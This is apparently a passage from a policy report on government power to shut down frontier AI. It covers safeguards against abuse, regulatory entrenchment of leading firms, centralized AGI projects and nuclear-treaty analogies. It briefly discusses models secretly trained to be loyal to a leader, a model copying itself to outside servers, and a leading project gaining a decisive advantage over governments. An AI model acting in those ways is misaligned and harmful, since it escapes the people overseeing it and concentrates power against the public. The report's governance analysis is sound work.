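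Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They identify three main dangers: AI systems openly built to be loyal to a particular leader, systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and a small group with exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

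A shutdown power could create the third danger overnight. Suppose three developers supply most of the AI that courts, newspapers, opposition parties and government departments use. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could declare an emergency, order all three to shut down their systems, and keep the military's own systems running. Opponents would lose the AI they used for analysis, translation and cyber defence just when they had to organise, while the president's side kept its own.

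Governments have already abused the power to shut down telephone and internet services. Egypt's authorities cut off almost all of the country's internet access for five days during the protests of January 2011. When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, it disrupted phone and internet services the same morning. The Norwegian operator Telenor at first published the orders it received, then announced two weeks later that it could no longer do so.

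An overseer could also help prevent a coup by stopping a project if its auditors discover that someone is training a model to be secretly loyal to a minister or a chief executive. This works only if the overseer can inspect military and intelligence projects and does not answer to the person it is investigating. The federal bills described earlier mainly target companies. A law that covers every private developer but exempts the government's own AI would make a coup from inside the government easier.

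Several limits would help prevent abuse. Any order that takes more than one major developer offline could require the consent of legislative leaders from different parties, and lapse after 24 hours without a vote. Courts and legislatures could keep AI systems that the executive cannot switch off. The overseer should be slow to automate the final shutdown step, because if chips stop automatically when a licence expires, no engineer can refuse to carry out an obviously illegal order. These limits would be harmful if several developers' models shared a dangerous flaw and all had to stop within minutes, which is probably the strongest argument for letting a single official order a very short pause.

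### Safeguards and the delay they add

Ryoji Morii, a governance consultant quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, points out that officials can abuse a shutdown power that is too concentrated, and that nobody can use one in time if it is too diffuse. In the fast case from the start of the report, a model could copy itself to outside servers within 72 hours and a well-prepared overseer needed 50 hours, which leaves 22 hours for the delay that safeguards add. The delays in the table are rough estimates for an overseer that has rehearsed its procedures.

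| Safeguard | Abuse it mainly prevents | Delay before the order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for monitoring and ordering | Punishment, extracting concessions | 2–6 hours |
| Approval by several parties | Seizure of power, punishment | 1–3 hours |
| Court approval beforehand | Punishment, seizure of power | 12–48 hours |
| Court review afterwards | Punishment, extracting concessions | None |
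| Published reasons | Punishment, secret deals | None, if they follow within days |
| Automatic expiry | Extracting concessions, long punishment | None |
| Compensation | Extracting concessions | None |
| Tamper-evident logs | Widening surveillance, theft of secrets | Seconds |
| Data limits | Theft of secrets, widening surveillance | None to several hours |

Separate bodies and joint approval would together add at most nine hours, which is within the time available. If getting a judge's approval first took another 24 hours, the total would be 83 hours and the order would come too late. A day or two in court matters much less for a lasting order against a project that is not about to escape.

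Governments could give monitoring and the power to order shutdowns to separate bodies, as American aviation already does to some extent. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only make recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. An AI monitor that cannot give orders has less to gain from exaggerating a danger, and a body that can order shutdowns but has no inspectors cannot search for evidence against an enemy. This separation achieves little if the same president can dismiss the heads of both bodies.

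Requiring several officials to approve a shutdown order need not be slow. Suppose that each official has a 10% chance of going along with a corrupt order and an 80% chance of answering the phone within an hour, independently of the others. If an order needs the approval of any three of five officials, a corrupt one succeeds about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single official. At least three of the five will answer within the hour 94% of the time, compared with 80% for one official. But if all five owe their jobs to the same leader, they may act together, and the group may be no safer than a single official.

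Nuclear and aviation regulators can issue orders that take effect immediately and defend them afterwards. In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Under the commission's current rules, a company can ask a presiding officer to suspend the immediate effect of such an order by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion" rather than adequate evidence.

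When the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding before the National Transportation Safety Board, which must answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same time limits, but the company would have to petition the Secretary who issued the order. Sending the petition to an independent board instead would not delay the shutdown, and it would make threatening a baseless shutdown much less useful to an official. The board would need technical staff and clearance to see secret evidence.

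Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the June order when it issued it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress, but it sets no deadline and does not require the report to be published. It would also exempt the companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full description of a flaw could help attackers. An overseer could publish the legal basis, the type of danger and the test result within three days, and give the technical details only to the court and the company.

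Shutdown orders can be made to expire automatically, but officials can get around the limit by renewing them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission could suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days, yet it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. A shutdown law should explicitly prohibit such renewals. Automatic expiry does not delay a shutdown, but it forces the overseer to gather evidence during the pause, and a dangerous model could come back into use if the investigators are slow.

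**Compensation.** The US agriculture department pays farmers for poultry that it destroys to stop bird flu, partly to encourage them to report sick birds. AI developers might likewise report more problems if a mistaken shutdown would not ruin them. Because taxpayers would pay, compensation would do little to deter a malicious official directly. It could also make an honest official hesitate to order a shutdown, because the largest developers take in billions of dollars a month. Paying only when a court finds that an order had no reasonable basis would reduce this hesitation, but companies would then bear the cost of honest mistakes.

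**Logs and data limits.** Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. If a court and a legislative committee each hold a copy, the overseer cannot secretly rewrite the record of who searched for what. Such a log could have revealed the NSA's misuse of its alert list much sooner if someone independent had been reading it. It would not have revealed the bulk collection itself to the public, because the court had approved that in secret. Limits built into the verification equipment give stronger protection. If the equipment can report only whether a training run broke a rule, an official who wants to read users' messages must first change the equipment, and the company's engineers might notice.

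## Entrenchment of leading companies and states

Even an honest overseer could make today's leading AI companies and governments very hard to displace. The rules around shutdown orders, such as audit requirements, licences, limits on training and exemptions for the state's own projects, would contribute more to this than the orders themselves.

### Why safety rules weigh more on newcomers

Much of the cost of obeying a safety law does not depend on a company's size. Suppose auditors, security staff and lawyers cost a developer $30 million a year. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 6% for one that earns $500 million, and 60% for one that earns $50 million.

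Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, unintentionally favored the largest technology suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut the number of suppliers they used for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

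A licence is a higher barrier, because a newcomer cannot sell anything until officials approve. Between 1950 and 1974, America's Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines, and it granted none. The Board's job included keeping existing airlines profitable, and an AI overseer would not have that duty. Officials who license AI would still have a reason to refuse newcomers, because the public would blame them for a disaster caused by a company they had approved but would not hear about the start-ups they refused.

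Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that obeying a rule may do little to reduce the harm it targets, or that the rule may serve one goal at the expense of another. They think AI licensing could have both problems. A licence tied to compute would miss some dangerous models, because small models keep matching older large ones. Its cost would also drive out smaller developers and leave fewer outsiders able to find flaws. If the requirements were heavy enough, the licence would amount to a partial ban.

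Guha and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from other industries. In a sample of 63 new drugs and biological treatments, the median cost of reaching the US market was $1.14 billion, and new high-risk medical devices faced serious competition only from established manufacturers. Much of the money spent on drugs pays for trials that protect patients, so the cost does not prove that drug licensing is a mistake. Studies of licensed professions had mixed results. Quality improved in some previously unregulated health-care jobs, but making requirements ever stricter brought diminishing returns. Guha and colleagues expect disclosure and registration to harm competition less than licences would. The incidents of 2026, which happened after they wrote, weakened the case for their doubts about how much danger AI models add, but their argument about competition does not depend on those doubts.

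A cap on training could protect the leaders more completely than any compliance cost. Under MIRI's draft treaty, companies could keep selling existing models that exceed the limit, but no newcomer could legally train a model of the same size or do the research that might let it catch up with less compute.

A law requiring every developer to be able to switch off its models would in effect ban open-weight releases, because nobody can recall published weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry's leaders bend the rules to their own advantage. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replies that open-weight models are harder to keep safe. Both can be right, because a rule with a sound safety reason can also remove a competitor.

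### Learning from the companies it regulates

The overseer would need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a complete proposal for a federal approach in June 2026, while Washington was still looking for one. The proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI did nothing improper by publishing it, but officials who learn from the leading companies what is feasible will tend to require what those companies already do. A newcomer with a different way of making models safe would then have to copy the leading companies' methods.

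The White House went further in September with a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would gradually correct the imbalance. Mandatory audits would create a market for independent verification, and engineers could build careers in it outside the AI companies, as financial auditors do outside the firms they examine. But if the law covers only five developers, an audit firm that loses one may lose a fifth or more of its business, which gives it a strong incentive to be lenient. Public funding, or assigning auditors as California's panel suggested,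 would weaken that incentive.

### Whether small firms would escape

Supporters of the current bills answer that small developers are exempt. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, and ties coverage to research spending.

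This is a good reply for the next few years. But a size threshold creates an awkward step, because a company that crosses it takes on all the duties at once. French companies bunch at 49 employees because many labour rules begin at 50, and an AI developer near the line might similarly stop growing or sell itself to a larger rival. Duties that rise in stages, as in the FRONTIER Act, make the step smaller.

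But as dangerous models need less compute, supporters cannot promise both that small firms will stay exempt and that the law will keep covering those models.

Another reply is that shutdown orders fall on the leaders first, since they reach dangerous abilities before anyone else. The June order did hurt a leader, Anthropic, whose customers hurried to its competitors. But a large company can survive a long interruption better than a small one. If a 60-day order stops one of a large company's ten products, the company keeps most of its income, while a start-up with a single product may go bankrupt.

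### What the companies lobbied for

If oversight mainly protected leading companies, they would probably campaign for it. Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this in October 2025, and *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". When OpenAI asked California to toughen its AI safety law in August 2026, an expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help the company keep its head start by hindering competitors.

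Some evidence fits the concern that regulation entrenches leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits to the transparency rules of California and New York. Trade groups opposed it, including a network backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But the law covers only the largest developers, so it puts no direct burden on newcomers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements as a sign that the companies do not expect compliance to be onerous. OpenAI also supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News.

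Other evidence points the opposite way. A Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in early September that Anthropic supported the proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Days later, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) set out OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety requirements.

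Many of the same companies had tried to override state law. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all argued for a single federal standard, and that an attempt to put one into the 2025 defence bill failed, the second such defeat that year. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating model development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

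Most of the disclosed election money also favours lighter rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who want less regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 61% from a year earlier, though the total does not show what the companies lobbied for.

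On this record, the largest companies mostly want uniform, light rules. That is also a form of capture, but it is more likely to produce a weak overseer whose audits reassure the public than rules that keep start-ups out. Anthropic is the main exception, but Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that its leaked federal bill put the company "on the defensive".

### Governments that exempt themselves

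The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American bills mainly target companies. The Pentagon has said that the US military is becoming an "AI-first" force under agreements with Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection, according to a news story reposted by Representative Ted Lieu's office. A government in this position can deny others capabilities that it holds itself, and it relies on the companies it is supposed to police.

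This has already happened on a small scale. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 in June, and the NSA's request in December would have limited the companies' cryptography research to a team coordinating with the agency. Both moves had plausible security reasons, but they also favoured the government's own access.

A model can escape from a military laboratory just as it can from a company's, but governments exempt secret projects because inspectors might leak what they see. Inspectors with security clearances could apply the same safety triggers to these projects and report to a legislative committee instead of the ministry that runs the project. If governments keep the exemption, other countries will reasonably conclude that the rules are meant to restrict them.

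### A single project under state control

Some plans would go further and bring all frontier development into one government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might run one safely, without taking a position on whether it should. The government might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry for national defence, to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

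A single project's main safety advantage is that it could set one standard for pausing without the fear that a careless domestic competitor would overtake it. Technical teams would have to argue to a board of experts that it was safe to continue at four points: before training, after the first phase of training, before any internal use, and before giving the model new permissions. Congress would give the board binding authority, and the board would need more than a simple majority to approve moving to the next stage.

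This raises the question of who could shut down the overseer's own AI. The first three rows of the table come from Hastings-Woodhouse's design, and the others cover the remaining possibilities.

| Who | How they could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any member of the technical staff | Immediate halt through a designated colleague | A halt of more than an hour needs senior approval |
| The expert board | Refuses to let the project continue | The President nominates its members |
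| The President | Orders a halt through the same colleague | May care most about beating a rival country |
| The legislature | Cuts off funding or changes the law | Slow, and may not know what is happening |
| A foreign power | Inspections under a treaty, or sabotage | Needs an agreement, or risks a war |

The first three protect well against an accident that the project's leaders want to prevent. They are much weaker if the President wants to continue, because everyone in those rows works for the executive branch or owes their job to it. The Senate must confirm members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one model for the board, but President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as outside the scope of the design but says it deserves serious consideration.

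*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one project with several on racing, security and power. Merging them would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. A single project would be easier to defend against theft, but it would also attract more determined thieves. The clearest effect is on power, because a merged project would be closer to the government and would have no competitor with the skill to expose its misconduct or a commercial reason to give the rest of the world access.

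Rules could require the project to sell access and accept checks, but its leaders could abandon those rules because the project's survival would not depend on them. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably bad on balance, but it calls the question very unclear and says its judgement depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Its researchers put the chance of a disaster from loss of control below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept the same analysis and still prefer one project.

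Forethought suggests a middle course in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. That body would be an overseer in the sense used here. It could stop the leading project and would have no AI of its own to protect.

### What the nuclear treaty did with two classes of states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known case of countries writing an unequal distribution of power into law. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

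In 1963 President Kennedy warned that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many governments also decided against building a bomb because of American protection and the cost.

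The resentment has lasted as long as the treaty. Its disarmament clause has no deadline, and although the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to around 12,000, none of the five has given up its weapons. India, which could join only by disarming because of the cut-off date, refused, and its officials called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Yet in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual ban on nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty, giving it a benefit that members had given up the bomb to obtain. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

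If an AI treaty let only the United States and China keep frontier models, other countries would give up more than they do by forgoing nuclear weapons. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but it might fall steadily behind without advanced AI. The United States and China could offer to share the benefits, for example through cheap access to their models for hospitals, schools and laboratories. But a foreign government can cut off such access overnight, as events in June 2026 showed. The offer would be more credible if the receiving countries hosted some of the computers and had a vote on when to switch them off.

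Shared ownership would give them that vote. In a podcast on an international AGI project, Rose Hadshar of Forethought discusses the "Intelsat model", named after the satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964. Members held shares and votes in proportion to their use of the network. The American member began with about 61%, and a later agreement capped any member's vote at 40%. The leader accepted a smaller share over time, and other countries joined instead of building competing networks.

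The comparison is weaker on power, because owning most of a satellite network does not let a country dominate its partners. Hadshar also considers whether the first developer of AGI could become a world government in practice. An international project might do so as easily as a national one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether such a project is desirable and what its best version would be.

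### Why the arrangement might not end

Unpopular controls often weaken because enforcing them takes so many people. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. An overseer whose AI systems read every data-centre log would need far fewer staff, so it could keep enforcing a rule long after most people had stopped supporting it. If only the overseer may use the most capable models, nobody else has equally good tools to check its claims that the danger remains.

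A ban may also have no agreed condition for ending. It could be set to last "until it is safe", but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the ban ends only when someone produces one, it could last indefinitely, and the governments and companies it protects may also be the ones judging the evidence.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so those who want the power to continue must win a vote. But renewal can become a habit. If legislators vote every two years and renew 90% of the time, the power has a 35% chance of surviving for 20 years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Congress repeatedly extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act while the phone-records programme run under it was secret. After the programme was leaked, Congress had to choose between reforming the power and losing it at the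 next expiry date, in June 2015. The section lapsed in 2020. A sunset clause for an AI overseer would therefore work much better if the overseer had to publish, before each vote, how it had used its powers.

International sunset clauses can fail too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons received new promises on disarmament and regular reviews, but they gave up their strongest bargaining tool, the threat of letting the treaty expire.

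A fixed end date also creates a safety risk, because developers could stockpile chips and start a huge training run as soon as a ban expired. Governments could avoid this by relaxing the limits in steps. For example, they could raise the training limit tenfold if independent testers found that the safeguards had held for two years at the current level, and lower it again if the safeguards failed at the new level. The testers should have no stake in a leading project, and some should come from countries without one. Legislators could also close an agency whose purpose had ended. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines and set a closing date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which shut at the start of 1985.

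### Concentration without an overseer

Power could become concentrated even if AI is left unregulated. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. Forethought doubts that this alone would leave only one company, because a second project can pay for itself whenever the revenue is more than double the cost of training. It worries more that the leading project could automate its own research, improve faster than anyone could follow, and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, including governments. That project would then hold power without being subject to a sunset clause, courts or elections.

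Forethought's remedies include outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models, and a duty to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If training compute doubles every six months and efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so that rule would keep competitors about 11 months behind (ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years).

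An overseer with these powers would work against entrenchment, while one that mainly granted licences would make it worse. But every company that bought the weights would have another copy that could be stolen.
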